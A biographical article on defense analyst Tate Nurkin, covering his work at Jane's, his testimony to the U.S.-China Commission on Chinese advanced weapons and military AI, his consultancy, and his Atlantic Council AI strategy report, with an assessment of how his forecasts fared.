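# Tate Nurkin: career and main work, from Jane's to OTH Intelligence Group

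## Education, early career and twelve years at Jane's

Tate Nurkin is an American defense analyst who writes about future weapons, the arms industry and the military competition between the United States and China. He spent twelve years at Jane's, the defense information publisher, and founded a consultancy, OTH Intelligence Group, in March 2018. He is also an outside fellow at two Washington think tanks, the Atlantic Council and the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments. In 2016 he wrote about artificial intelligence as one of several technologies, including drones and data analytics, that were drawing commercial technology firms into defense. A few years later he was lead author of an Atlantic Council strategy paper devoted to AI. His audience includes the officials, arms companies and members of the US Congress who decide which military AI gets funded.

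### Education and first posts

Nurkin earned a bachelor's degree in history and political science at Duke University and a master's in international affairs at Georgia Tech's Sam Nunn School. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published the fullest record of his career, *Mr. Tate Nurkin*, when he appeared before it in 2018. That record lists three employers before Jane's: the modeling, simulation and wargaming group of the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, the Strategic Assessment Center of the government contractor SAIC, and Joint Management Services, a small defense consultancy in Atlanta. Most of this work supported US defense and intelligence agencies, according to the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments' *Tate Nurkin*.

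None of the biographies gives dates for these jobs, and the Atlantic Council lists them in the opposite order, so their sequence is unclear. According to Nurkin's own author note from September 2016, he had 20 years of experience in futures work, so he would have started around 1996, which leaves about a decade for the three posts. Nearly all of these details come from organizations that employed him, host him as a fellow or invited him to speak.

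### Jane's and its owners

Fred T. Jane, a naval enthusiast, founded Jane's in 1898 to document the world's warships. The company gathers information from open sources, which anyone can lawfully obtain, and sells the results to governments, security agencies and defense companies. It became known for reference books such as *Jane's Fighting Ships*, but databases and analysis now make up much of its business. Janes (2020), as the company now spells its name, reported that by November 2020 it had almost 400 specialists and covered 41,000 pieces of equipment.

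Nurkin joined Jane's in March 2006, when it belonged to Woodbridge, the holding company of Canada's Thomson family. Woodbridge had bought it for $110 million in 2001, according to domain-b's *Venerable defence publication, Jane's, goes on the block for $184 million* (2007). Woodbridge sold Jane's to IHS, a Colorado supplier of technical information, in June 2007. The press release in DefenceTalk's *IHS Acquires Jane's Information Group* (2007) gives the payment as 4.399 million new IHS shares, worth about $183.5 million. In 2016 a merger turned IHS into IHS Markit, a much larger data company with revenues of about $4 billion.

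IHS Markit sold Jane's to the private equity firm Montagu in 2019, after Nurkin had left. The trade newsletter Flashes & Flames, which broke the story in *Jane's sold to private equity*, reported that the price was believed to be $470 million. Janes remains close to its intelligence customers. In May 2026 it appointed Randy Nixon, who had earlier run the CIA's Open Source Enterprise, as its US president (Janes, 2026).

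### From advisory services to a futures center

IHS listed Nurkin as Director of Jane's Strategic Advisory Services on an archived staff page from July 2011. He also managed the company's Defense, Risk and Security Consulting practice, though the biographies do not give the years. In 2013 he became the founding head of the Strategic Assessments and Futures Studies (SAFS) Center. The center published general analysis under the Jane's name and did customized work for clients on geopolitical competition, future military capabilities and the defense industry.

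Later biographies make Nurkin executive director of the SAFS Center from 2013 onward, but documents from the time give other titles. When he testified on China's space program in February 2015, the agenda of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (2015) listed him as Managing Director of Research and Thought Leadership, while *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (Nurkin, 2015) gave his title as Senior Director. In September 2016 he was still a senior director, by then explicitly of the SAFS Center. The title Executive Director appears in the 2018 record, so the biographies probably applied his last title to the whole period.

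By 2018 Nurkin was also on the Jane's leadership team and represented the company on a council of chief analysts from IHS Markit's ten business lines. From 2015 he gave guest lectures and ran tabletop exercises at the National Defense University, the US military's graduate school in Washington. These were for a program on how a country's arms industry affects its long-term strategic position, especially in Asia.

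### Scenario planning, red teaming and wargames

Scenario planning assumes that nobody can forecast a complicated environment well enough to rely on one outcome. The analyst lists the forces that could change the client's world and picks out those that are both important and uncertain. The analyst then imagines one of them changing a great deal, describes the resulting future in some detail, and does the same with another. The client tests its existing strategy against each future to find where it would fail. It can then make the moves that make sense in every future now, and keep those that would help in only one in reserve in case that future arrives. The last step is to list signposts, which are events that would show one of the futures drawing nearer.

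Red teaming needs only one plan and an opponent. A group takes the adversary's side, works out what it wants and can do, and looks for the easiest way to defeat the plan. The planners then fix the weak points, and the group may attack again. This fails when the red team thinks like the planners, which can easily happen if they all come from the same office.

A wargame adds interaction between opposing sides. The organizers set an opening situation and assign players to sides, and each side chooses its moves based on what it knows. Umpires or a set of rules determine the result, which becomes the situation for the next turn. Much of the value comes from the discussion afterwards, when the players go over the reasons for their choices, because a single game follows only one of many possible paths. In the Atlantic Council's *Nurkin discusses wargaming on Janes World of Intelligence podcast*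 (2021), Nurkin complained that people often misunderstand wargames. He described them as a collaborative tool with "real intersections with scenario planning", for bringing analysts together with the people who have a stake in the decision. In practice, a written scenario can supply a game's opening situation, and a red team can play the enemy.

### A worked example: Defence Industry 20YY

In 2016 the SAFS Center applied the scenario method to the arms industry in *Defence Industry 20YY*, a commercial product that looked about 20 years ahead. IHS's sales brochure, *Make Your Next Move With Confidence*, offered a written report and a half-day briefing, with contributions from Jane's and from IHS Markit's specialists in energy, shipping, technology and country risk. A free summary, *The Future of the Global Defence Industry* (Nurkin, 2016), explains the reasoning and ends by inviting readers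 to buy the full product.

Nurkin's case for the method is that it builds uncertainty into a plan "rather than seeking to eliminate it". He wanted futures that were plausible and provocative, even if they were not the most likely ones. Each of the three isolates one driver:

- *Industry Insurgency* is about competition. Defense spending grows, above all in emerging markets, but new exporters arrive in force in the early to mid-2020s and squeeze the established companies. Five national industries become competitive across the whole range of equipment between about 2022 and 2028, and smaller rivals take particular niches.
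- *Divergent Disruptions* is about technology. The richest militaries buy ever more expensive systems. Poorer ones respond with cheap weapons aimed at the weaknesses of those systems, and step up their efforts to acquire advanced technology illicitly.
- *Failing Frameworks* is about politics. The Western-led order gives way to another over 20 years or more, alliances shift, and countries that import arms spread their orders among more suppliers in case a friendship sours.

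Nurkin based the scenarios on five forces. New actors were entering the market, including emerging-market firms with "good enough" products and easy financing, and high-tech companies from outside defense. New technologies were changing what militaries would ask for, and he sorted these into four "capability revolutions", an early form of the framework in his later reports on defense technology. The other forces were the unravelling of political and economic arrangements, tighter regulation of supply chains and of contested technologies such as autonomous strike, and a squeeze on research budgets that would push companies to pay for innovation themselves.

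AI belonged mainly to the first of these forces because commercial firms held the expertise. Nurkin expected low margins, slow government purchasing, worries over intellectual property and ethical objections to deter some of those firms from defense work. As evidence of the difficulty, he cited the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental, the Pentagon's outpost in Silicon Valley. The US defense secretary replaced its leadership in May 2016 because progress had been slow. The same announcement included a second office in Boston, which Nurkin took as proof that the Pentagon meant to persist.

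The signposts were the part a client could use day to day. Nurkin gave two for *Failing Frameworks*: Britain's vote to leave the European Union, and Turkey's turn away from the West and possible reset with Russia after the failed coup of July 2016. A company with a large Turkish order might take these as a reason to look for other buyers, or for a second source of parts made in Turkey, before a government forced it to.

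Ten years later, some of this can be checked, most clearly a table of expected growth in military research and development spending, by region, up to 2020. It forecast that North American spending would fall by 7.1 percent in 2018, 1.8 percent in 2019 and 5.2 percent in 2020, a cumulative drop of about 13.5 percent. The Pentagon's research budget, which makes up nearly all of the region's total, instead rose in each of those years and passed $100 billion in fiscal 2020. The table came from the IHS budget forecasters, not from the scenarios, but Nurkin's argument about a funding squeeze rested partly on it.

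The expectation about technology firms was more accurate. In June 2018 Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, after thousands of employees objected. The Turkish signpost was also well chosen, since Turkey received Russian S-400 air defense missiles in July 2019 and the United States expelled it from the F-35 fighter program.

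The scenarios are much harder to score. South Korea's sales of tanks and howitzers to Poland in 2022 look like *Industry Insurgency*, and Ukraine's cheap drones look like *Divergent Disruptions*. But the free summary does not name the five rising industries, and the forecast window runs to 2028. Some events will nearly always match scenarios this broad. The scenarios may still be useful to a company that wants to test a strategy, but the matches are weak evidence of Nurkin's skill as a forecaster.

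### The World Economic Forum councils

Between 2014 and 2018 Nurkin also served two terms on expert councils of the World Economic Forum, which runs the annual Davos meeting. The Forum had set up its Global Agenda Councils in 2008 with the government of the United Arab Emirates. The councils had no decision-making power. According to the Forum's *1,500 world leaders, pioneers and experts volunteer to tackle global challenges* (2014), some 1,500 volunteers sat on 86 single-issue councils for the 2014–2016 term, and their ideas fed into Davos and the Forum's regional and industry meetings.

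Nurkin joined the council on nuclear security in July 2014 and was lead author of its white paper, the World Economic Forum's *The Future of Nuclear Security* (2016). The Forum dates the paper to 9 March 2016, while his biographies date it to April. The paper again used scenarios, but over a far shorter period. Thomson's article for the Forum's website, *Think the nuclear threat ended with the Cold War?* (2016), highlights three that the council thought could occur within 6 to 24 months: a further breakdown between Russia and neighboring NATO states, a crisis between China and Japan, and nuclear proliferation across the Middle East. All the scenarios shared the danger of unintended escalation.

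The council thought technology made that danger worse. Hackers might "spoof" a nuclear state into retaliating against an attack that had never happened. Drones carrying explosives might hit the pools where power stations keep spent fuel, spreading radiation without a nuclear weapon. Much of the necessary equipment and know-how was already on sale to anyone. Nurkin told Thomson that old models of deterrence were not enough for such an environment. A companion article, the World Economic Forum's *Is the nuclear security threat growing?* (2016), added very fast and accurate missiles to the list and criticized the lack of focused international discussion of these technologies.

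Because the scenarios cover such a short period, they can be compared with what happened. The most serious nuclear crisis of the next two years was over North Korea, which tested long-range missiles and a powerful nuclear device in 2017. It is not one of the three Thomson picks out, although the companion article described the situation there as more dangerous than in the early 1990s, when the United States came close to war.

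In June 2016 the Forum reorganized the network around the "Fourth Industrial Revolution", its founder Klaus Schwab's name for the combined effect of new digital, physical and biological technologies. The mandate of the new Global Future Councils named artificial intelligence and biotechnology, according to the World Economic Forum's *United Arab Emirates to Host Annual Meeting for Shaping the Future 2016* (2016). There were far fewer councils than before. The World Economic Forum's *UAE Minister Gergawi* (2016) reported 35 groups and just over 700 experts at their first meeting, in Dubai that November. Nurkin began a two-year term on the international security council in July 2016, with a brief to work out how these technologies would affect defense and global security. He left Jane's before the term ended.

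## Advice to Congress on China's advanced weapons, 2018

Nurkin's last major project at Jane's was *China's Advanced Weapons Systems* (2018), a study for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. Congress created the Commission in October 2000 to report each year on what trade with China means for American national security, and to recommend laws and policies. It holds hearings with outside witnesses and pays for research, but it cannot make policy. Nurkin set out much of the study's argument in testimony on 15 February 2018, and the Commission released the full report on 10 May.

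### The earlier testimony, on China's space program

Nurkin has testified to the Commission twice, according to his biography from the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA). He first testified on 18 February 2015, at a hearing on China's space and counterspace programs. The Commission later described his subject as the "inputs" to the space program, meaning where China got its technology.

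Nurkin named four ways China obtained space technology and expertise from abroad: agreements with foreign governments and space agencies, links between universities, espionage, and joint ventures with or purchases of Western aerospace companies. Russia had been the most important partner, training Chinese astronauts and supplying the suit for China's first spacewalk. Most of the trade was legal. Since the Chinese military controlled the space program and the same state companies built rockets and missiles, Nurkin assumed that anything China bought for civilian use could end up in a weapon.

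He thought China was better at improving single technologies than at making complicated systems work together. Its state companies also faced too little competition. Engines came first on his list of technical gaps. At the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Hearing on China's Pursuit of Defense Technologies* (2023), chairman Carolyn Bartholomew said Chinese industry still struggled to build high-performance engines for fighter aircraft.

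Nurkin wanted export controls to guard a small number of critical technologies closely and let companies compete for the rest. American rules were so strict that European space companies had begun designing products without restricted American parts, so China still got advanced technology and American suppliers lost the business. He also suggested working with China on space science, which he considered a low-risk area. In 2011, Congress had barred NASA from such cooperation without special permission, and it has kept the ban.

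Some of his dates were close. China finished its global satellite navigation system in 2020, as planned, and its space station in 2022, about two years later than he expected. He also warned that China might have the only habitable station after the early 2020s. That assumed the International Space Station would lose its funding around 2020, but its partners have since extended its operation to 2030.

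### How Jane's produced the 2018 report

The Commission asked for bids in the spring of 2017. The National Interest's *Congressional Request For Proposal Solicits Expert Report on Chinese Weapons* (2017) described the job as a one-time, unclassified report. Jane's could not choose its subjects freely, because the Commission had set priority areas. The article's list of these areas begins with maneuverable warheads and directed energy weapons, which are lasers and high-power radio or microwave weapons.

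Nurkin was the lead author, and the Commission credited Kelly Bedard, James Clad, Cameron Scott and Jon Grevatt as contributors. The team used open sources and interviews, and held a workshop in October 2017. Nurkin founded OTH Intelligence Group in March 2018 and then finished the report as a senior associate of Jane's. The report is dated 12 May 2018, two days after its release.

The footnotes to the February testimony cite Jane's own magazines, speeches by American officials, American news sites, Chinese state media and papers from Jane's specialists in electronic warfare. Readers can check most of this, but a good deal of it comes from people with something to promote. For example, the evidence that China was building cruise missiles able to take on new tasks in flight was what an employee of a Chinese missile maker told *China Daily*, a state newspaper. Nurkin was more skeptical of China's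 claim to have overtaken the United States in electric propulsion for ships, which he called "apocryphal".

### Intelligentized warfare

Nurkin told the Commission that China's military was going through three transitions at once:

- It was moving from defending its land territory to controlling the nearby seas and keeping American forces out of them.
- It was beginning to operate much farther from home, in the Gulf and the Indian Ocean, and had opened its first overseas base, in Djibouti.
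- It was preparing to move from "informatized" to "intelligentized" warfare.

Informatized warfare depends on networks. Sensors find a target and pass its position to a commander, who sends orders to a ship or missile battery. The side that shares information faster has the advantage. In intelligentized warfare, AI does more of the interpreting and deciding, and machines carry out parts of the mission without waiting for instructions. Nurkin expected intelligentized warfare to supplement informatized warfare at first and to replace it over about two decades, by the late 2030s.

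Nurkin put AI at the top of his list of concerns because it could make some existing kinds of military power less important. The United States led in most of them and would probably continue to, even if China spent decades trying to catch up. AI could let China compete in a new field where the American lead was smaller, and Nurkin thought China might get ahead there by the start of the 2030s.

In July 2017, China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Nurkin thought the short timetable showed the government's confidence. He also listed several of China's advantages, including huge amounts of data, fierce competition between Chinese technology companies, researchers returning from the United States, and a market large enough to make Western companies share technology. But he accepted that the United States still led in AI overall and that there were fair doubts about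 the quality of some Chinese research.

AI also makes it harder to judge an opponent's strength, because satellite images of ships don't show how good their software is. Nurkin quoted a warning from Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, that American forces would not see many of an enemy's advances "until we fight them".

Nurkin said that the prospect of China overtaking the United States in military AI within "the next decade – plus" should not be dismissed. This is a reasonable argument for paying attention to Chinese AI, but it is vague as a forecast because almost no outcome could prove it wrong.

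### Drone swarms and the cost of shooting them down

Nurkin's main example of AI on the battlefield was the drone swarm, in which drones communicate and divide up the work without a person controlling each one. Some carry cameras, while others carry weapons or jam radars. A few may be decoys, meant only to draw fire. When the defenders switch on their radars to deal with the decoys, they reveal their positions, and other drones or long-range missiles can attack them. If the defenders destroy several drones, the rest reassign the jobs and continue.

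In June 2017 the state-owned company China Electronics Technology Group flew 119 networked drones together, which Nurkin described as a world record. He took the test as a sign of China's growing skill. It showed that the company could coordinate a large group of drones in the air, but nobody was jamming them or shooting at them. The plans he described called for hundreds of drones that could change their mission during an attack.

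Swarms are also expensive to defend against. According to an article Nurkin quoted about a Pentagon swarm test, a few $45,000 missiles are a good way to shoot down an $18 million Reaper, a large American drone, but a poor way to stop a small commercial drone flying with 102 others. One missile for each of the 103 drones would cost about $4.6 million, while the drones would cost the attacker only about $100,000 if they were $1,000 each. The defender might also run out of missiles before the attacker ran out of drones.

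Later wars have supported the point about cost. From late 2023, American warships in the Red Sea fired missiles costing around $2 million each to stop Houthi drones that cost a small fraction of that. In September 2025, Russia sent about 800 drones and decoys against Ukraine in one night. These cheap weapons became a serious problem for air defense even though they used little AI. Most flew to set targets and did not cooperate with each other, so they were not swarms in Nurkin's sense.

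### Which weapons came first

The 2018 report ranked five kinds of weapon by their priority for China:

1. Counter-space weapons
2. Unmanned systems
3. Maneuverable warheads
4. Directed energy weapons
5. Electromagnetic railguns, which fire projectiles with electric current instead of explosives

The team treated AI separately. According to the Commission, the team expected autonomous unmanned systems and AI to become China's main priority in the long run, with unmanned systems overtaking counter-space in the late 2020s. AI came first on the list in the testimony because that list was about danger to the United States.

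Counter-space came first because American forces depend heavily on satellites to communicate, navigate and find targets. China does not need to match the whole American military if it can keep American forces from using those satellites. Nurkin described four ways to do this: missiles fired from the ground, satellites that approach other satellites, lasers or similar weapons, and hacking.

Maneuverable warheads threaten ships and bases. An ordinary ballistic missile follows a fairly predictable path, which makes it easier to intercept and less able to hit a moving target. China's DF-21D and DF-26 missiles were thought to carry warheads that can steer toward an aircraft carrier. A hypersonic glide vehicle also maneuvers, at more than five times the speed of sound. Nurkin worried that a weapon seen as unstoppable would tempt governments to strike first in a crisis.

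He found weak points in most of these programs. The anti-ship missiles were already in service, but they relied on a chain of sensors and communications to find a moving carrier, and American forces could attack that chain. China was still working on how to steer a glide vehicle and communicate with it at hypersonic speeds. Its unmanned boats, submarines and ground vehicles were less advanced than its drones.

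### What the United States should do

Much of Nurkin's advice followed from the cost problem. He wanted air and missile defenses with a "deep magazine", meaning many shots before reloading, and a low cost per shot. Lasers and railguns, which fire very fast projectiles, seemed to fit. He also recommended American glide vehicles, more unmanned systems, reusable rockets, small satellites that would be easier to replace, and ways to navigate without GPS. For electronic warfare, he suggested systems that use AI to identify an unfamiliar radar or jammer and work out a response on their own.

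Buying these weapons would also require a faster purchasing process. The Pentagon can use contracts called other transaction agreements, which are exempt from many of the usual rules and suit companies that do not normally work for the military. Nurkin wanted the Pentagon to improve and expand these agreements, and its use of them has grown a great deal since.

His other main recommendation was to protect technology at home. Military and commercial technology increasingly overlapped, so a car company or a university might unknowingly have something China's military wanted. He proposed that the government bring industries together to decide which technologies mattered most and agree on how to guard them. In August 2018 Congress passed laws that widened the screening of foreign investment and ordered controls on exports of emerging technologies. The investment bill had been before Congress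 since November 2017, so his testimony did not prompt it.

### How the Commission and the press used the work

The Commission opened its press release with the finding that the United States had "only a decade at most" to find ways of countering these weapons. Further down, it noted that the United States still had an overall advantage. It added a disclaimer that publishing the report did not mean the Commission or any of its members endorsed the conclusions.

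The Washington Free Beacon, a conservative news site, covered the release and emphasized intelligentized weapons. It quoted the prediction that the systems would be a feature of the strategic landscape "in a decade. Or less", and attributed the report to the Commission, although it also said that Jane's analysts had produced it. Nurkin had cited two of the site's articles in his testimony, both on China's Strategic Support Force, the branch that then handled space, cyber and electronic warfare. The coverage therefore publicized the report but was not much of an independent check on it.

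The Commission hired him again, and in December 2024 it published a report by OTH Intelligence Group on Chinese remote sensing, the observation of the earth from satellites and aircraft.

### The forecasts, eight years later

Nurkin's clearest mistake was his forecast that China's glide vehicle was several years from entering service, "perhaps not until the late 2020s". China showed the DF-17, the missile that carries the vehicle, at a parade on 1 October 2019. Fielding began in 2020, according to the Pentagon's 2021 report on China's military. In 2023 Bartholomew told the Commission that many experts considered China's hypersonic missile program the most advanced in the world.

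A better estimate was already public. In December 2017, seven weeks before the testimony, the analyst Ankit Panda reported in *The Diplomat* that American intelligence expected the DF-17 to be ready around 2020. Nurkin himself counted seven tests, six of them successful, which also suggested a mature program. Anyone who planned around his date would have expected up to ten years to prepare a defense but would have had about two. The American interceptor designed for glide vehicles is not due until the 2030s.

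The forecast that unmanned systems would overtake counter-space is much harder to check. China does not publish budgets detailed enough to show which of the two has priority, and the late 2020s, the period the forecast covers, are not over. At a parade in September 2025 China showed large underwater drones and unmanned combat aircraft, which fits the prediction. But space remains important too, and in April 2024 China broke up the Strategic Support Force and gave space its own branch, the Aerospace Force.

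Nurkin also repeated a warning by the American general Nina Armagno that by 2025 Russia and China would be able to threaten every American satellite in any orbit. This has not clearly come true. According to Pentagon reports up to 2024, China had a working missile for attacking satellites in low orbit but was still pursuing the ability to destroy those in the highest commonly used orbit.

The window of "a decade at most" runs until 2028. The warning about Chinese progress looks sound because China has glide vehicles in service and displayed a naval laser at its 2025 parade. The American response has been slow. The Pentagon's Replicator program aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems by August 2025 but delivered only hundreds. The US Army was still fielding its first battery of hypersonic missiles at the end of 2025.

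The advice on railguns has turned out badly so far. The US Navy stopped work on its railgun in 2021 after spending around $500 million. Nurkin had warned of one of the main obstacles, the gun's need for about 25 megawatts of power. He quoted an article saying that only the Zumwalt-class destroyers could supply it, and the Navy was building just three of those. China tested what appeared to be a railgun on a ship in early 2018, but it is not known to have put one into service either.

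Nurkin had offered other guns and lasers as alternatives to the railgun, and these have done somewhat better. In September 2020 an American howitzer shot down a target standing in for a cruise missile, using a projectile first developed for the railgun. The Navy has also tested a laser against drones from a destroyer. In December 2025 President Trump announced a new class of battleship that is planned to carry a railgun, so that weapon may still return.

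## OTH Intelligence Group and work as an independent analyst since 2018

Nurkin founded OTH Intelligence Group LLC in March 2018, a month after he stopped running the SAFS Center at Jane's. The Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments describes it as a defense consulting and research firm. In military usage, OTH stands for "over the horizon". The firm appears to sell much the same services Nurkin had worked on at Jane's: custom research, and exercises such as wargames and scenario workshops.

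Little else about the business is public. A private American company of this kind does not have to publish accounts, so outsiders don't know its revenue, its size or most of its clients. The missing client list matters because Nurkin writes about the arms industry and its markets, and readers cannot tell which companies in that industry, if any, pay him. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission and armasuisse, the Swiss defense procurement agency, have published work by Nurkin or the firm. He also continued to work with Jane's, first as a senior associate and then as co-author of a report in 2020.

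The firm's December 2024 study for the Commission examined Chinese remote sensing. It addressed a weakness Nurkin had pointed out in 2018, that China's anti-ship missiles depend on sensors. According to the Pentagon, China had more than 359 intelligence and surveillance satellites by January 2024, over three times as many as in 2018.

### The DEFTECH Scan

Nurkin's longest-running publication since leaving Jane's is the *DEFTECH Scan*, a free survey of new defense technology. He began writing it with armasuisse in January 2019, and it came out every two months. It is part of an armasuisse research program called Deftech (Defence Futures Technologies). Quentin Ladetto, who heads the program, co-wrote at least two issues in 2021.

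The program's staff look for technologies that could break with present trends and imagine how someone might use them for or against Switzerland. As armasuisse's *Technology Foresight* (2023) explains, they then work out what each would mean for the Swiss armed forces. They use fiction as well as more formal methods. A small country has good reason to do this early, because it buys its most expensive weapons abroad and keeps them for a long time. Switzerland's F/A-18 fighters date from the late 1990s, so the officials who chose them also decided what the air force would fly a generation later.

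Horizon scanning, the method behind this kind of publication, is simpler than scenario planning. The analyst reads company announcements, research papers, budgets and news of military exercises, and picks out whatever looks new. The analyst then judges how mature each item is, whether a laboratory result, a staged demonstration or a weapon in service, and considers what the technology would change if it worked. Regular issues let readers follow an item from one stage to the next, and can supply the signposts that a scenario exercise needs.

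Some issues of the *DEFTECH Scan* had a theme. The January 2020 issue covered AI and the "intelligentization of warfare", the Chinese idea that Nurkin had explained to the Commission two years earlier, and considered how AI-enabled technologies might change the way armies fight. According to the Atlantic Council's *Nurkin's January 2020 Deftech Scan report released by Armasuisse* (2020), Nurkin stressed how unpredictable the effects of the new capabilities and the rivalries they created would be. This was more cautious than his testimony, which had suggested dates by which China might overtake the United States.

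The March 2021 issue, by Nurkin and Ladetto, was about the effects of COVID-19 on new military capabilities (Atlantic Council, 2021). Their August issue was broader, covering cyber operations, missiles, ways of improving human performance, and new materials. According to the Atlantic Council, they suggested in it that materials research at universities and applied institutes could shape how companies design and build aircraft and other defense equipment over the next decade. This is useful to a procurement agency deciding which laboratories to visit, but it isn't much of a forecast, because they named no material and almost any progress would fit.

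Scanning for new technology also has a weakness, which the war in Ukraine exposed soon afterwards. Much of the fighting in 2022 and 2023 depended on how many artillery shells and small consumer drones each side could get. Neither was new, and a survey of inventions is a poor guide to the supply of existing weapons.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the scans have changed what the Swiss military bought. In August 2023 armasuisse was still advertising a new scan every two months, but it did not name the author. Nurkin's role in the series is clear for 2019 to 2021 but uncertain after that.

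### Can China supply a war far from home?

In 2018 Nurkin told the Commission that China's military was beginning to operate much farther from its coast. *China's Logistics Capabilities for Expeditionary Operations*, which the Commission released on 15 April 2020, examined whether China could keep forces supplied at that distance. Jane's produced the report. Chad Peltier, a senior analyst in its consulting business, wrote it with Nurkin and Sean O'Connor, who analyzed satellite images for Jane's.

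Peltier was the lead author and had testified to the Commission on the same subject that February. The Atlantic Council called Nurkin a "supporting author", so the report is weaker evidence of his own judgment than the 2018 study is.

The team examined four things, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Military Logistics* (2020):

- the means China had of supplying forces overseas
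- its ideas for how to use them
- its internal timetable for becoming a global military power
- its use of civilian organizations to support the military

The first of these depends largely on ships, aircraft and ports. A warship far from home needs more fuel, food and spare parts within a few weeks, which it can get from a supply ship or in a port. Since December 2008 China has sent a series of naval groups, usually two warships and one supply ship, to protect shipping from pirates in the Gulf of Aden. That is enough when ports in the region will sell fuel and nobody is attacking the supply ship. In a war, some of those ports would close and the warships would use fuel much faster. They would also need more missiles, and navies generally have to load the larger ones in port.

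China could improve its position by building more supply ships or acquiring bases. In 2020 its navy had roughly a dozen supply ships for work with the fleet, but only two were large and fast enough to accompany an aircraft carrier. The US Navy had about 30 supply ships. China's base in Djibouti, which opened in 2017, gave its ships in the Gulf of Aden their own place to resupply and make repairs.

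Civilian companies can fill part of the gap. When Libya collapsed into civil war in 2011, China evacuated about 35,000 of its citizens, mostly on chartered airliners and ships. The military sent one frigate and four transport aircraft. A law in force since January 2017 requires Chinese transport companies to help the armed forces when called on. But airliners cannot deliver tanks, and merchant crews may not be willing or able to sail into a battle.

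The report concluded that China was still some way from being able to support a major operation in a distant region, though Jane's expected it to keep working toward this through 2030. According to Defense News' *China's global logistics chain making strides* (2020), China had invested heavily in being able to impose "unacceptable costs" on an enemy nearer home, inside two lines of islands. The first runs from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines, and the second passes through Guam. China was also doing more disaster relief and counter-piracy work farther away.

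Peltier had told the Commission in February that the subject was changing rapidly, as the Chinese navy brought in new surface warships and amphibious assault ships, which carry troops and their landing craft. New warships make China stronger, but they also need supplies. Without more supply ships and usable ports, a bigger navy may not be able to fight any farther from home.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission drew the same distinction between near and distant regions in its next annual report. *China's Growing Power Projection and Expeditionary Capabilities* (2020) described a military that was already strong in East and Southeast Asia and was trying to extend its reach to the Indian Ocean, Africa and perhaps Latin America. It expected China to lay the groundwork for a network of bases and of logistics sites with both civilian and military uses. China's aims included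 protecting its sea routes and other overseas economic interests, and keeping the United States out of a conflict over territory that Beijing claims.

This assessment has held up fairly well. In a later report, the Pentagon judged that China was "very likely already considering and planning" for more logistics facilities beyond Djibouti, according to TWZ's *Pentagon Warns Of China's Increasing Capacity To Project Naval Power*. In April 2025 China and Cambodia opened a joint support and training center at the Ream naval base, on the Gulf of Thailand. Earlier that year two Chinese warships sailed around Australia with a single supply ship. The voyage alarmed the Australian public and showed that China could reach the area, but a peacetime cruise by two warships is far from the large operations Jane's had in mind.

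### Two fellowships

Both of Nurkin's think tank fellowships are nonresident, so he is not on the staff of either. At the Atlantic Council he belongs to Forward Defense, its program on future warfare, and to the Indo-Pacific Security Initiative. The Atlantic Council has published most of his long reports since 2019.

The Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA) is a smaller organization, best known for its wargames and studies of long-term military strategy. It lists Nurkin's subjects as future warfare, military innovation and the Asia-Pacific. Its biography of him mentions three reports, but the Atlantic Council published two and the third was the 2018 study by Jane's, so the fellowship seems to be more an affiliation than a steady source of publications.

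Neither biography gives a starting date. The Atlantic Council's describes a paper as due in the fall of 2019, and the newest work in CSBA's is from December 2020. Both organizations present him as a current fellow, but pages this old are weak evidence of what he is doing in late 2026. The evidence for OTH is more recent, since the remote sensing study shows that the firm was active at the end of 2024.

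### Podcasts, articles and talks

Much of Nurkin's public commentary from these years continued the argument of the 2018 weapons study. In March 2019 he discussed China's unmanned systems on *ChinaPower*, a podcast from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank. A year later he talked about Chinese weapons technology on *Acquisition Talk*, Eric Lofgren's podcast about Pentagon procurement.

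In May 2020 Nurkin turned to the American side in *Out of the Stone Age*, an article for the trade site Defence iQ. He argued that the Pentagon had begun to find new partners and had become quicker at managing its investments and the risks of new technology, but that bureaucracy and, above all, military culture still hindered it. According to the Atlantic Council, he wrote that the Pentagon still had one foot "in a rapidly closing Stone Age".

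There was good evidence that the Pentagon had changed how it bought technology. In a post published the same month, Lofgren (2020) put spending through other transaction agreements, the flexible contracts Nurkin had recommended to Congress, at $11.4 billion for 2018 and 2019, more than twice what the government spent through its main research program for small businesses. But the figure shows only that officials were using a faster kind of contract. A company can win one, build a good prototype and still wait years for an order, because a different office with its own budget decides what the troops get. Nurkin's complaint about culture still applied in November 2025, when the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced another overhaul of the purchasing system, again because it was too slow and risk-averse.

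Nurkin returned to AI in an undated talk on military drones for ITSS Verona, an international group that studies security. According to the Atlantic Council, he said that people were "starting to see the actual deployment of autonomous capability", including lethal autonomous weapons and swarms, and called these ethically controversial. In 2018 his main example of a swarm was a Chinese test flight. Israel's use of linked drones in Gaza in May 2021 is often cited as the first time an army used a swarm in combat.

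## Atlantic Council reports on AI and defense technology

In December 2019 the Atlantic Council published *A Candle in the Dark*, a proposed AI strategy for US national security, with Nurkin as lead author. His co-author was Stephen Rodriguez, a consultant and investor who had also started out at Booz Allen Hamilton. By then the White House had issued an executive order on AI and the Pentagon had its own strategy, but no plan covered the whole government. Nurkin and Rodriguez (2019) called American efforts "sporadic, decentralized, and uncoordinated". They criticized the executive order for setting no priorities among AI technologies and providing no new money.

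### A strategy for the whole government

Nurkin and Rodriguez set three goals. The first was to get more help from American technology companies in developing safe and trustworthy AI for national security. The second was to strengthen the United States and its allies in their competition with China, and the third was to steer the world's use of AI toward liberal values such as privacy and the rule of law. The strategy has five parts:

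- *Direct*: choose which uses of AI matter most, fund them, and set up a task force to clean and combine the government's scattered data.
- *Engage*: persuade technology companies to work on national security, and make the government an easier customer.
- *Govern*: pay for research on AI safety and lead the writing of international standards.
- *Compete*: form a technology group of leading democracies, recruit more AI experts, and use wargames and red teams to study how China might respond.
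- *Protect*: guard AI technology against theft and against investors working for a rival.

Their spending priorities included defenses against disinformation and cyberattacks, software to sort intelligence, and the adaptive electronic warfare systems that Nurkin had recommended to Congress. They also wanted AI for training, for predicting vehicle breakdowns, and for unmanned systems that work alongside people.

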